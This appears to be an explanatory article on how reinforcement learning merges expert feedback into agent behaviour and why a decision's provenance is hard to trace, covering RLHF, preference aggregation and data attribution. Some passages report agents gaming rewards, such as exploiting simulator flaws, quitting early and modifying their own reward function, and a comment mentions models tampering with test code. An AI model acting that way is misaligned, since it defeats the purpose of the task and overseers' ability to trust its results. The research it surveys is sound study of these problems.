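# Tracing a reinforcement learning agent's decisions to expert feedback

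## Reinforcement learning and the points where experts enter it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, a program that acts in some environment, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Engineers have used it to play board games, steer balloons through the stratosphere, control robots and train the language models behind chat assistants. People who know the task shape nearly all of these agents. They write the reward rules, demonstrate the task, mark behaviour as good or bad, choose between two attempts, take over the controls or give advice. All of this counts as expert input, whether it comes from a flight instructor or a paid labeller comparing two chatbot answers. When the trained agent later does something surprising or harmful, people will want to know whose judgement influenced it. Answering them requires some knowledge of how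 the agent learns and what each kind of expert input contributes.

### A car at a junction

For example, a simulated self-driving car approaches a junction while a van comes from the left. The *state* is the information the car's software has at a given moment: its speed, its distance from the line and the van's position. The *action* is to brake or to accelerate. After each action, the simulator moves to a new state and returns a *reward*, a single number. An engineer might set the reward at 10 for clearing the junction, −1 for each time step before that and −100 for a collision. The run ends once the car has crossed or crashed.

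The *policy* is the learned rule by which the agent chooses actions. Running it produces a *trajectory*, a recorded sequence of states, actions and rewards. The *return* of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards, with each reward multiplied by a discount factor γ once for every step of delay. With γ at 0.9, a car that brakes, waits one more step and then crosses receives rewards of −1, −1 and 10, so its return is −1 − 0.9 + 8.1 = 6.2. *Value* is the average return the agent can expect. V(s) is the value of state s, and Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on.

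Accelerating at once earns 10 if the van is far enough away and −100 if it is not. Braking has the higher value when the chance of a collision exceeds about 3.5 percent. If the engineer had set the penalty at −20 instead, that threshold would be about 13 percent. The engineer's choice of penalty therefore affects the level of risk at which the car brakes, even though nobody specified that level directly.

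### How the agent learns

The car does not start out knowing these values. Q-learning, the classic method for finding them, keeps a table of estimates and adjusts one entry after each step. Saulières (2025), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, gives the update as

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The reward that followed the action is r, and s′ is the state in which the car ended up. The maximum runs over the actions a′ available in s′, and the learning rate α sets the size of the adjustment. Suppose the table holds 2 for braking. The car brakes, receives −1 and lands in a state whose best action has an estimate of 5. With α at 0.1, the bracket comes to −1 + 4.5 − 2 = 1.5, so the entry moves from 2 to 2.15. Over many runs it approaches the true figure of 6.2. Watkins and Dayan proved in 1992 that the estimates converge on the optimal values if the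 agent visits every pair of state and action infinitely often, a result that *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) restates. The finished policy picks the action with the highest entry.

A table is impractical when the state is a camera image, so most current agents use neural networks instead. Many of them adjust the policy directly rather than learning Q-values. The car drives a batch of runs under its current policy, then the algorithm works out which actions led to better returns than expected and changes the network's parameters to make those actions more likely. The car drives a new batch with the updated policy, and the cycle repeats. Researchers call this the policy-gradient loop. Its common form, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), discourages large changes to the policy in any single update. Murphy (2024) explains in *Reinforcement Learning*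 that policy-gradient methods provably reach a local optimum for many kinds of policy, while Q-learning can diverge once a network replaces the table, but that the gradient estimates are noisy and learning can be slow.

The two families also differ in whose experience they can use. PPO learns only from recent runs of the current policy. Q-learning can reuse old steps from a store called a replay buffer. As Murphy notes, methods of this kind accept actions from any source, including human demonstrations, so the buffer can hold an instructor's braking as well as the car's own.

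### Someone has to supply the reward

Retzlaff, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, argue that reinforcement learning always has a human in the loop, even when the agent ends up working alone. They divide the process into four phases, which are development, learning, evaluation and deployment. During development, a specialist defines the states, the actions and the reward. Experts can guide the learning directly, and during evaluation they judge whether the agent is ready. At deployment, customers and users decide where it will work. Taylor, who also co-wrote that paper, had already made its core argument more bluntly in *Reinforcement Learning Requires Human-in-the-Loop Framing and Approaches* (2023). Responding to the thesis that maximising reward is enough to produce most of the abilities we call intelligent, Taylor argues that the reward function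 "must come from somewhere", and that with current methods it comes from a person.

The word "loop" is arguably wrong for an engineer who writes three numbers and has no further role. Murphy also lists two ways of training language models in which no person needs to judge individual answers. The rewards can be ones that a program verifies, or they can come from a reward model that learns from another AI's feedback. Taylor concedes that algorithms may one day find and learn tasks on their own, and limits the claim to applications with real-world consequences. Still, somebody chose the program that verifies the answers or the AI that provides the feedback. Tracing decisions requires only the weaker claim that every such agent depends on at least one human judgement about what success is.

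The argument also implies that the search should cover the designer's choices of state and actions, which are expert input even though they are not usually called feedback. If the designer leaves cyclists out of the state, the car cannot yield to them, and no set of labels will contain the reason. Taylor makes a similar point about actions, noting that too small a set rules out the best behaviour and too large a set slows learning.

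### What each kind of expert input adds

The more familiar forms differ in the physical thing they leave in the training process.

| Form of expert input | At the junction | What enters training |
|---|---|---|
| Reward design | An engineer sets −100 for a collision | A function that computes a number at every step |
| Demonstration | An instructor drives the approach | A sequence of states and actions |
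| Good/bad label | An observer presses "good" as the car slows | +1 or −1, attached to a moment of behaviour |
| Preference label | A reviewer watches two clips and picks one | A pair of trajectories with an order |
| Correction during a run | A safety driver hits the brake | Replacement actions, and the fact that someone stepped in |
| Advice | A traffic engineer recommends yielding when the view is blocked | A suggested action, a ban on an action, or a sub-goal |

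Reward design is in one sense the most transparent of these, because anyone can read the rule. But success is often rare or hard to define, so designers add smaller rewards along the way, a practice called reward shaping. They might reward the car for slowing early. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) warns that shaping tends to reward things that usually accompany the goal but have no worth in themselves. Taylor recalls a simulated bicycle that rode in circles and a boat that got stuck in a reward loop instead of finishing its course.

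Training can use an expert's demonstration in several ways. The agent can copy it directly, which is called behavioural cloning, or an algorithm can use it to raise the value estimates of the actions the expert took. An algorithm can also infer the reward the expert seemed to be pursuing. Kaufmann and colleagues doubt that this inference is generally reliable, and add that people often demonstrate behaviour other than what they would want from a machine. In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) turn demonstrations into comparisons by pairing each one with a trajectory of random behaviour and marking the demonstration as preferred. This adds comparisons to the training set that no expert made, though the assumed preference is sensible, and pairing with random behaviour worked better in their tests than pairing with other imperfect behaviour.

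Two well-known methods interpret good/bad labels differently. TAMER treats a label as a sample of the action's long-run value under the best possible policy. COACH treats it as a sample of how much better the action is than what the agent would normally do. Under COACH, a "good" label for braking is therefore informative only while braking is better than what the car usually does. Once the car always brakes in that situation, the same label should have no effect.

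Kaufmann and colleagues call a change during the run an "intervention" and reserve "correction" for an improved version supplied afterwards. An expert who corrects afterwards leaves both versions on file, whereas a safety driver who brakes in time leaves no record of what the car would have done next. Developers can treat the intervention as negative feedback on the behaviour just before it, use the driver's actions as a short demonstration, or do both.

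Expert advice may leave the least trace in an agent's records. Retzlaff and colleagues describe methods that alter the policy directly, and others that prune actions so the agent never tries them. A car barred from accelerating when its view is blocked collects no experience of doing so, and its log will contain repeated uneventful stops.

All these forms rely on software to turn what a person did into something an algorithm can use. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) describes a process that starts with a measurement, such as a button press, a slider position or a spoken remark, and later translates it into an update.

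### From preference labels to a reward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which helped make chat assistants usable, relies mostly on preference labels. A preference label is a person's judgement that one of two trajectories or responses is better. People find it easier to make these choices consistently than to give consistent scores out of ten, but Kaufmann and colleagues point out that each label carries little information.

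RLHF has three stages:

1. The agent produces behaviour, and people compare samples of it. In control tasks these are short clips; for a language model they are two or more answers to one prompt.
2. An algorithm fits a *reward model*, a function that assigns rewards in a way that agrees with the labels as far as possible.
3. Reinforcement learning, often PPO, trains the policy to earn a high score from the reward model.

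With simulated robots and games, the stages usually repeat, so people judge new behaviour as the agent improves. The agent does not have to wait for their judgements. Language models normally learn first to imitate answers written by people, and the third stage includes a penalty for drifting too far from that starting point. The finished assistant has therefore been trained on demonstrations as well as preferences. Some newer methods train the policy directly on the labels, without a reward model.

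The second stage needs a bridge between a choice and a number. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives the probability that a person prefers trajectory τ₁ to trajectory τ₂ as

P(τ₁ ≻ τ₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(R(τ₂) − R(τ₁)))

where R is the total reward that the model assigns to a trajectory. Suppose a reviewer prefers a gentle stop to an abrupt one. If the reward model gives the gentle stop 3 and the abrupt one 1, the formula yields a probability of 0.88 for the choice the reviewer made. If the scores are the other way round, it yields 0.12. Fitting means adjusting the reward model's parameters until the recorded choices, taken together, become as probable as possible.

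The formula uses only the difference between the two totals, so adding 5 to both changes nothing, and the labels cannot fix an absolute level of reward. Each label also constrains a total over many steps. The reviewer may have disliked one jerk of the wheel, but the fitting procedure must spread the penalty over the whole clip, using other labels to narrow it down where they can. A label's effect also depends on what the model already predicts. In the example, the label's effect on the gap between the two scores is about seven times stronger when the model had the order wrong than when it had it right.

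The model assumes that people sometimes judge wrongly, and are more likely to do so when two clips are close. This allows for occasional mistakes but provides no way to distinguish them from considered minority views. Labellers may also be able to mark two clips as equal, which the software counts as a tie, or as incomparable, in which case it discards the pair.

### Three questions inside "explain this decision"

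Ask why the car braked, and three quite different answers can all be right.

The first answer is that the van was closing in. Without the van in the camera image, the car would have driven on. This answer identifies the features of the situation that the agent responded to.

Another is that its training objective penalizes collisions heavily. Some methods show this by splitting the reward into named parts before training and learning a separate Q-value for each. If accelerating carried a 10 percent chance of a crash, its value under the original rule would be −1, made up of 9 for progress and −10 for collisions. Braking would be worth 6.2, all from progress. The agent would brake because of the collision penalty, since accelerating has the higher value for progress.

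One can also explain the behaviour by identifying the inputs that taught it to the agent. For example, an instructor may have demonstrated stopping at junctions like this one, or reviewers may have kept choosing the clips with early braking. The record of these inputs is the behaviour's *provenance*.

Researchers do not divide the subject quite this way. Saulières reviewed more than 250 papers on explainable reinforcement learning and found no agreed classification. Milani, Topin and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, give the first question its own category but group the other two under explanations that draw on the learning process or on the formal definition of the task. Those two are easy to separate, though. For example, two cars might brake in exactly the same situations, one having learned to do so from a collision penalty and the other by copying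 an instructor. The cars differ only in their training, so a map of the image regions that matter could look the same for both.

Tracing a decision to its data also matters to people outside the laboratory. Retzlaff and colleagues mention that it would help to credit the people who produced the data, and possibly to pay them. It could also help to assign blame. Yet Milani and colleagues list only two of the 49 papers they selected as representative under identifying influential training data. Both papers concern influential transitions, the single steps of experience from which an agent learns. In the junction example, most of those steps would come from the car's own driving, and someone would still have to trace an influential transition to the engineer, instructor or reviewer whose judgement made it influential.

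## How training merges expert judgements into numbers that do not name their source

A trained policy is a long list of numbers, none of which is labelled with an expert's name. Some of the information that would identify an expert is lost before learning starts, when software turns a judgement into a label or a score. More is lost as the algorithm combines judgements and spreads their effects across situations.

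### From a reason to a number

Suppose a reviewer compares two clips of the car at the junction and picks the one in which it stops early, because in the other clip a cyclist had to swerve. This adds one label to the training set, identical to the label from a reviewer who picked the same clip because the braking was smoother. If the car later brakes smoothly but too close to cyclists, nobody can tell from the labels whether any reviewer thought about cyclists.

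Scores can also merge different judgements. *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two critiques, one calling a response redundant but correct and the other calling it compact but full of typos. Both might become a reward of 0.8. *Text2Grad* (2025) points out that a single score doesn't show where in the response the error is. Some remarks, such as "I'm not sure, maybe try again?", have no obvious score, so whoever writes the conversion rule has to choose one.

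Luo and colleagues also point out that developers typically discard the reasoning an AI judge writes before scoring a response and keep only the score. Their method instead trains a language model on the written critiques, and in pilot experiments it matched or beat strong methods that use scores. Reducing judgements to scores therefore seems to be partly a convention, at least for language models.

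### Many experts, one reward

Suppose 100 labels compare response x with response y, and 70 of them prefer x. With no other data on the two responses, the Bradley–Terry model fits the reward gap that gives x a 70 percent chance of winning:

R(x) − R(y) = ln(0.7 / 0.3) ≈ 0.85

The fitted reward gap between x and y is 0.85 whether 70 experts were certain that x was better and 30 were equally certain that y was, or all 100 leaned towards x with 70 percent confidence. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) draws on earlier proofs that, once the annotators' identities are removed, infinitely many mixtures of individual preferences produce the same proportions, and no amount of further data reveals the true mixture.

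An annotator's identity is an example of *hidden context*, which *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) defines as anything that affects a label but is not an input to the reward model. The paper proves that a reward model fitted to data with hidden context ranks responses by *Borda count*, a voting rule that scores each response by the average probability that it is preferred to the other responses. The proof assumes unlimited data in which every pair of responses appears equally often.

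Merging labels this way can lead a reward model to score a response above one that most experts prefer. If 60 percent of experts rank three responses A, B, C, and the other 40 percent rank them B, C, A, then A beats each of its rivals 60 percent of the time and averages 0.6. B beats A only 40 percent of the time but always beats C, so it averages 0.7, and the reward model scores it above A. B's higher score comes from the comparisons with C, so an investigator who wants to know why an assistant gave answer B, and who looks up the labels comparing it with A, will find that most of them favour A.

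Borda count also doesn't measure how strongly people hold their preferences. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college admissions chatbot whose users mostly come from high-income families. Most of them would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose each mention of the grant lowers the benefit to 80 percent of users by 1 unit and raises it for the other 20 percent by 20 units. Mentioning the grant then raises the average benefit by 3.2 units but loses 80 percent of the comparisons, so the chatbot learns to withhold the information, although no user judged that poorer students should go without it. The paper also proves that no algorithm can always recover the ranking by average benefit from comparisons alone. Annotators may also have an incentive to misreport their preferences, as voters do under Borda count.

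The paper includes a test on real preference labels from a public dataset. Half the labellers had chosen the more helpful response and half the more harmless one. The researchers trained one reward model on each group's labels and a third on all the labels, then showed the models pairs of responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into giving a harmful answer. The model trained on harmlessness labels preferred the harmful response in 3.7 percent of cases, the one trained on helpfulness labels in 52.4 percent, and the combined model in 25.1 percent. The hidden context was which instructions the labellers had followed, and one extra column in the dataset would have preserved it.

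Forced choices can also make people appear to disagree when they would accept either answer. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) give the example of the date of Malaysia's independence, which could be 1957 (the Federation of Malaya) or 1963 (the formation of Malaysia). They asked 20 Malaysian participants to mark each of three responses to a prompt as acceptable or not, with three people judging each prompt. For 79 percent of the 107 prompts, a majority accepted at least two responses, so keeping a single winner would discard at least one response that most judges found acceptable.

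The 79 percent figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because chance alone could produce it. Participants accepted about 65 percent of all responses, and accepting that share at random would have left roughly 80 percent of prompts with two or more majority-supported responses. The participants' written justifications are better evidence, since they gave coherent local or practical reasons for accepting responses that a single-winner rule would drop. A reward model also scores every response instead of keeping only the winner, so the 79 percent figure overstates the loss.

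### How a penalty spreads backwards

Reinforcement learning then carries each reward back to earlier moments. The Bellman equation describes how. It sets the value of a state to the expected immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state:

V(s) = E[ r + γ V(s′) ]

Suppose the car passes through three states on its way to a collision, and the engineer has set a penalty of 10 that applies only in the last. With γ at 0.9, the last state has a value of −10, the second −9, and the first −8.1.

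Someone who inspects the earliest state sees only its value, −8.1. A penalty of 8.1 for approaching too fast would have given the same value. So would a penalty of 4.05 for speed and another of 5 for the collision, because 4.05 + 0.81 × 5 = 8.1. These rules express different judgements about what is wrong with the manoeuvre, and no one can tell from the value alone which judgement produced it.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out how far this ambiguity extends when an algorithm infers the reward from demonstrations or preferences. One source is *potential shaping*, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each step from s to s′, where Φ assigns a number to every state, with 0 for states that end the run. Along a trajectory, the additions cancel except for a term that depends only on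 the starting state, so the same policies remain optimal. In the example, setting Φ to 0, −9 and −10 for the three states moves the whole penalty to the first step. No number of demonstrations can distinguish reward functions that lead to the same expert behaviour, and the same is true of preference labels when the reward functions imply the same preferences.

Merging the judgements often does no harm. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) explains that when people can see the agent's behaviour in full, a complete set of their choice probabilities determines the return of every trajectory up to a constant. This is enough to determine the best policy, but it may not determine the reward at each step. The remaining ambiguity is a problem for an investigator who needs to know which rule made a car brake, though not for an engineer who only needs the car to be safe.

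### One network for every situation

Training a neural network on motorway driving can change what the car does at a junction, because the network uses the same weights in every situation, whereas a table of values has a separate entry for each.

Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, measured how much this happens in agents learning to play Atari games. A single update, typically computed from 32 steps of experience, changed the preferred action in about 10 percent of states. When the researchers asked more than 50 practitioners how many updates such a change would take, the median answer was 1,000. At the measured rate, the preferred action in an average state would change about a million times over ten million updates. Much of this change does not improve the policy. In Pong, each update still changed the preferred action in about 5 percent of states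 after the agent's performance had levelled off.

The churn continued when the researchers froze the data and the learning targets in turn. It fell sharply when they replaced the deep network with a linear one. It also fell under a training method that widens the gap between the best and second-best actions, so small errors in close decisions probably cause part of it.

*Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (2024) defines churn as the unexpected change in a network's outputs for states outside the current batch, and describes a cycle in which changes in the value estimates and the policy cause further changes in each other. An instructor's demonstration on a roundabout could therefore change the car's braking at a junction, and a log of which data went into each update would not show the connection. The Atari figures probably overstate the problem for other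 agents, though. The Atari agents choose the action with the highest estimated value, so a tiny change in the estimates can reverse a decision. In a policy that assigns probabilities to actions, the same change should shift those probabilities only slightly.

### Behaviour that no expert suggested

Agents also discover behaviours for themselves. Kaufmann and colleagues' examples include agents that exploited flaws in a simulator and agents that quit a game early to avoid negative rewards. Presumably nobody demonstrated or recommended quitting. The designer's penalties explain why training kept this behaviour once the agent had tried it, but not why the agent first tried it.

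Chance plays a large part in what an agent tries. Designers usually make it take some random actions, but Schaul and colleagues found that in many Atari games their agents learned well without any, because churn varied their behaviour enough. When the researchers removed both the random actions and churn's effect on behaviour, performance often collapsed. An agent therefore learns partly from experience that it has only because of side effects of earlier updates, and each change in the policy alters the data it collects next.

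Two training runs with the same experts can therefore produce agents that behave differently. *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hussing, d'Aliberti and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem in simulated control tasks, where small differences in starting weights or data order can produce policies that score alike but act differently. Its method makes the agent's choices more random wherever two estimates of an action's value disagree. Across 18 tasks, this reduced the divergence between runs by up to two orders of magnitude, though the agents needed somewhat more experience to learn.

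If two cars were trained with only the random seed changed and one brakes earlier than the other, expert input cannot explain the difference. Behaviour that recurs across many runs is more likely to reflect expert influence, although the environment could also cause it.

### Whether the reward survives as a goal

The alignment researcher Alex Turner (2022) argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that a reward makes certain actions more likely in certain situations and has no further existence inside the agent. On this account, the engineer's collision penalty does not sit inside the trained car as an outcome the car tries to avoid. In one of the essay's examples, a person presses a reward button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. The presses strengthen the computations that recognise rubbish and reach for it. If the robot later learns what the button does, its training so far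 would not lead it to press the button, because that training never reinforced decisions aimed at the button. Some theorems do guarantee a reward-maximising policy under certain conditions, but these require far more exploration than a real agent could survive.

In the main reply in the comments, Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, argued that gradient descent selects for policies that earn a lot of reward. A system that understands the world well will tend to earn more by choosing actions for their expected reward than by trying to complete the task, so training should come to favour the first approach. Steve Byrnes answered that early in training, while the task and the reward still coincide, an agent might adopt completing the task as its goal and then avoid experiences that would change that goal. Christiano thought that incomplete exploration could have this effect only if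 the reward matched task completion perfectly in practice, which is an extremely strong condition.

Turner has since given up one supporting argument. In *2025 era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*, Turner accepts that language models already have the concept of reward when reinforcement learning begins, so training could strengthen existing reward-seeking. Turner otherwise stands by the claim and cites an Anthropic experiment in which a model modified its own reward function in only 8 of 33,000 trials. This shows that tampering was rare in that model, but it reveals little about the model's motives in the other trials because, as Turner acknowledges, different motives can produce identical behaviour. One commenter thinks that recent models do optimise for reward in a weak sense, because they pursue whatever seems to count as solving the task, even if that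 means tampering with test code.

The disagreement affects what an investigator could find inside an agent. If Turner is right, the car contains habits that the penalty helped to form, and a search for the penalty itself will fail. On Christiano's view, a sufficiently capable agent would act on a prediction of what earns reward, and that prediction might resemble the engineer's rule. Turner limits the argument to policy-gradient methods such as PPO. Q-learning trains a network to predict future reward, so its outputs reflect the penalty combined with every other reward.

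### Labels compare two responses, but the policy writes one

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback to Improve Alignment* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) identifies a further obstacle with language models. Each preference label compares two responses to a prompt, while the policy takes a prompt and produces one response. A label that marks a concise answer as better than a rambling one therefore has no direct counterpart in the policy, and nobody can delete it from the policy as they might delete a demonstration. The label changes the reward model, whose scores then change the policy, mostly through new responses that no labeller has seen.

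Tracing a response back to the labels doesn't give a unique answer either. Liu and colleagues represent the response and each comparison as points in a feature space, then look for a weighted mix of comparisons that matches the response. They note that several mixes may fit.

The policy stage can also turn a modest majority into near-unanimity. Under the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model, the best policy multiplies each response's starting probability by exp(r/β), where r is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty, then rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose the starting model produces x and y equally often, and x's reward is 0.85 higher, the gap that came from a 70–30 split. With β at 1, the trained policy produces x 2.3 times as often as y. With β at 0.1, it produces x about 4,800 times as often, so the 30 labels in favour of y are almost undetectable in its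 output. Halpern and colleagues call this amplification of majority views "preference collapse".

Methods that skip the reward model use expert labels to directly adjust the policy's relative probabilities for the two labelled responses. Each adjustment still affects other prompts because they share the same weights.

### Reward models that keep the disagreement

Several research groups have tried to preserve disagreement in the reward model. Siththaranjan and colleagues have it predict a range of possible rewards for each response. One version predicts a mean and a variance, which the researchers use to calculate how much of the variation in reward the responses account for. This share was 0.89 on the helpfulness labels alone and 0.77 on the harmlessness labels alone, but 0.53 on the combined data. The drop suggests that the combined data lacks some relevant information, but does not show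 what is missing. Another version predicts a probability for each of several reward levels, and the researchers scored responses by the low end of the range. This model preferred the harmful response to only 13.4 percent of the jailbreaks, and its accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2 percent, compared with 68.2 percent for the ordinary combined model.

Comparisons alone cannot fully determine a mean-and-variance model, because doubling every mean and standard deviation leaves its predicted choices unchanged. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) supplements the comparisons with coarse quality ratings of individual responses, which an AI judge or another reward model can supply cheaply. These ratings help determine the model but add another source to trace. A single mean and variance also cannot represent two opposed camps of raters. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) allows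 distributions with several peaks and finds them more often for responses on which human raters disagree strongly.

Halpern and colleagues train a small set of reward functions instead of one. If 70 percent of annotators prefer x to y, functions with 70 percent of the total weight should score x higher. Each function can then train its own policy, so the minority view is preserved in a policy that someone can run. However, the functions do not represent particular people. The method needs no annotator identities, partly because people who match on every recorded trait can still disagree sharply.

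*Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) does keep the identities. It learns K shared reward functions V₁ to V_K and gives each annotator n a personal set of weights, so that the annotator's reward for a response is

r_n = w_n1 V₁ + … + w_nK V_K

An investigator could use this to see which annotators would have approved of a response. A high score from one annotator's weights shows that the response suits that person's preferences, but their labels may not have caused it, because everyone's labels shape the shared functions.

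### What pooling buys

A separate reward model for each expert would be easier to trace but much less reliable. If 70 percent of judgements favour x, an estimate from 100 independent labels has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, compared with about 14 for an estimate from one expert's 10 labels. Halpern and colleagues warn that dividing annotators into very small groups can leave too little data to train on, which is one reason to share reward functions among annotators even when their identities are known. Pooling is also sometimes harmless in principle. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that the pooled ranking matches the ranking by average benefit if hidden context adds the same kind of random noise to every response. The two rankings can differ when the context favours some responses over others, as with the Pell Grant.

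Pooling also extends expert input to situations that no expert has judged. Kaufmann and colleagues point out that because a reward model can score new behaviour, the agent can keep learning from episodes that nobody has labelled. Shared weights in the policy similarly let the car apply what it learned about vans at one junction to the next. A table with a separate entry for every situation would be far easier to audit, but the car would have to learn about vans again at each new junction.

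## Why the effect of one judgement cannot be read off the training log

Even a complete training log, with every action, score and update in order, would not show what effect one expert judgement had. The judgement changes the agent, which then tries different actions, so part of the later log may exist only because of that judgement.

### One score, two rounds

Suppose an agent values option A at 0.5 and option B at 0.4. In each round it takes the option with the higher value, then replaces that option's value with the signal it receives. In round 1 it tries A, and an expert scores the attempt at −1. A's value drops to −1, so in round 2 the agent tries B and receives 1. From then on it chooses B.

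An investigator could test whether the score mattered by deleting it and running the agent through the rest of the log. A's value stays at 0.5, the logged result of round 2 raises B's to 1, and the agent still ends on B, so the score seems to have had no effect on the choice.

Without the score, though, the agent would not have tried B in round 2. A would still have had the higher value, so the agent would have repeated A, earned its usual reward of 0.5 and kept choosing A. Replaying the log without the score hides that the score decided the outcome, because the log still contains the entry "tried B, earned 1", which is there only because of the score.

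| | A's value | B's value | Final choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training as it happened | −1 | 1 | B |
| Score deleted, log replayed | 0.5 | 1 | B |
| Score deleted, agent acts again | 0.5 | 0.4 | A |

The last row assumes that the expert watched only round 1. If the expert had stayed and scored A at −1 again in round 2, the agent would have switched to B in round 3, and the original score would only have made the switch happen one round earlier. The effect of the original score therefore depends on what the expert would have done in a situation that never arose.

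### Two effects of removing a judgement

*Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (Rege, 2026) turns this distinction into two definitions. Each training update has a weight, normally 1. With a weight of 0, the agent goes through the interaction but learns nothing from it. The investigator chooses a number to measure on the final agent, such as its probability of choosing B.

The *replay effect* is the change in that number when the investigator sets one weight to 0 and trains the agent on the same later data. The *interventional effect* is the change when the altered agent instead collects new later data. Because those data depend partly on chance, the interventional effect compares averages over all possible futures. In the example, the replay effect on the probability of choosing B is 0 and the interventional effect is −1.

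Both agents in the interventional comparison share the same history up to and including the judgement. Rege chose this cut-off because fixing the whole log would give the replay effect instead of the interventional one, and fixing less would average over histories in which the expert may have said something else.

Rege then shows how the two are related. The theorem concerns small changes in a judgement's weight, and the *influence* of a judgement is the rate at which the measured number changes as its weight rises:

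interventional influence = average replay influence + Σ q̇(c) F(c)

The sum runs over every possible future c. F(c) is the number the investigator would measure after that future, and q̇(c) is the rate at which that future's probability changes as the weight rises. The added term is what replay leaves out.

The effect of complete removal splits in the same way, provided F(c) refers to the altered agent. In the example, let F be 1 if the agent ends on B and 0 if it ends on A. The average replay effect is 0. Removing the score lowers the probability of the future "tries B, earns 1" from 1 to 0 and raises the probability of "repeats A, earns 0.5" from 0 to 1. The added term is therefore (−1 × 1) + (1 × 0) = −1, which is the whole effect.

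The term is zero if removing the judgement doesn't change the probabilities of the futures, or if every future leads to the same result. For example, a label that makes a car approach a junction from a slightly different angle will change the car's later data, but this won't affect the result if the car learns to brake from either angle.

### When later data do not depend on the agent

Rege proves that the interventional effect equals the average replay effect when the agent has no influence over its later data. The simplest case is a car that copies a fixed set of recorded demonstrations, because deleting one recording cannot alter the others.

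When a robot learns from a teacher, the effect of one piece of feedback is harder to isolate if the robot updates during the session. *Bridging Teacher Expectations and Robot Learning via Coupling Dynamics* (Dallas, Dallas and Louie, 2026) ranks teaching sessions by how often the robot learns during them. At one level the robot updates once, after the teacher has finished, so an investigator can delete one demonstration and reasonably hold the rest of the session fixed. At the top level the robot updates continuously, so each correction can change the robot's next move and therefore what the teacher corrects next.

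Language model training often combines the two situations. If developers collect all their preference labels before training, deleting one cannot change the others, so replay is adequate for the reward model. It is inadequate for the policy, because the policy learns from its own responses and would write different ones under a reward model fitted without the label. If labelling continues during training, later labels also depend on earlier ones.

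### Identical logs, different effects

More logs would not always solve the problem. Rege considers an investigator who knows the probability of every possible future in ordinary training and can replay the altered agent through each one. This is far more information than anyone could collect, but the investigator still cannot work out the interventional effect in general.

The proof constructs situations that look the same under replay but have different interventional effects. It is easier to follow with two imaginary reviewers. Training has two rounds, and a number θ summarises what the agent has learned after the first. θ is 0 after ordinary training and −1 if the investigator removes the judgement from round 1. In round 2 a reviewer approves or disapproves, and the investigator measures 1 for approval and 0 for disapproval. One reviewer tosses a coin. The other can see θ and approves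 with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−4θ))

When θ is 0, both reviewers approve half the time, so ordinary training produces the same mixture of logs with either. The replay effect is also zero for both, because replay keeps whatever verdict is in the log. But if the first judgement is missing, the coin-tosser still approves half the time, while the other reviewer approves 1.8 percent of the time. The interventional effect is therefore 0 for the coin-tosser and −0.48 for the other reviewer.

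Repeating the original training would not help, because θ would be 0 in every run. The investigator would have to change θ and watch what the reviewer does.

The construction relies on a reviewer who responds to something inside the agent. Many environments, though, respond only to what the agent does. In a driving simulator, for example, changing the weights of the car's network changes the van's speed only if it also changes how the car acts. The theorem rules out a method that works in every environment, but not methods that assume more about where the later data come from.

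### A reward that seems to backfire

The replay and interventional effects can also have opposite signs, so an investigator who relied on replay could conclude that a helpful judgement had done harm. Rege proves this for an agent that repeatedly chooses between two levers, each of which gives a reward of 1 or 0. The agent pulls lever 1 with probability p. After a reward of 1, the log-odds of the lever it pulled rise by the learning rate η divided by the probability of pulling that lever. After a reward of 0, the log-odds don't change.

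The agent starts with p = 1/4, pulls lever 1 and receives a reward of 1. Its learning rate in this round is (ln 3)/4, or about 0.27, which brings p to exactly 1/2. In round 2, lever 1 always gives a reward and lever 0 nearly always does. The proof requires a learning rate above 1 in round 2. The figures below are for a rate of 1.5, with lever 0 giving a reward 95 percent of the time. The investigator measures the final value of p.

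| What happens in round 2 | Probability, ordinary training | Final p, ordinary training | Probability, first reward removed | Final p, first reward removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lever 1 pays | 0.500 | 0.953 | 0.250 | 0.993 |
| Lever 0 pays | 0.475 | 0.047 | 0.713 | 0.043 |
| Lever 0 does not pay | 0.025 | 0.500 | 0.038 | 0.250 |

The first reward for lever 1 made the agent much more likely to choose that lever. If the agent acts for itself without this reward, its average final p is 0.29, compared with 0.51 after ordinary training. Replay keeps the probabilities of ordinary training and changes only the final values of p. Removing the reward then raises p by 0.012 on average, so the reward appears to have held lever 1 back.

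The misleading result comes from the row in which lever 1 gives a reward. Without the first reward, the agent has only a 1/4 chance of pulling lever 1, so the update divides by 1/4 instead of 1/2, and the logged reward in this row moves the agent twice as far in log-odds. Replay applies this larger step in half of all futures, although the altered agent would pull lever 1 in only a quarter of them.

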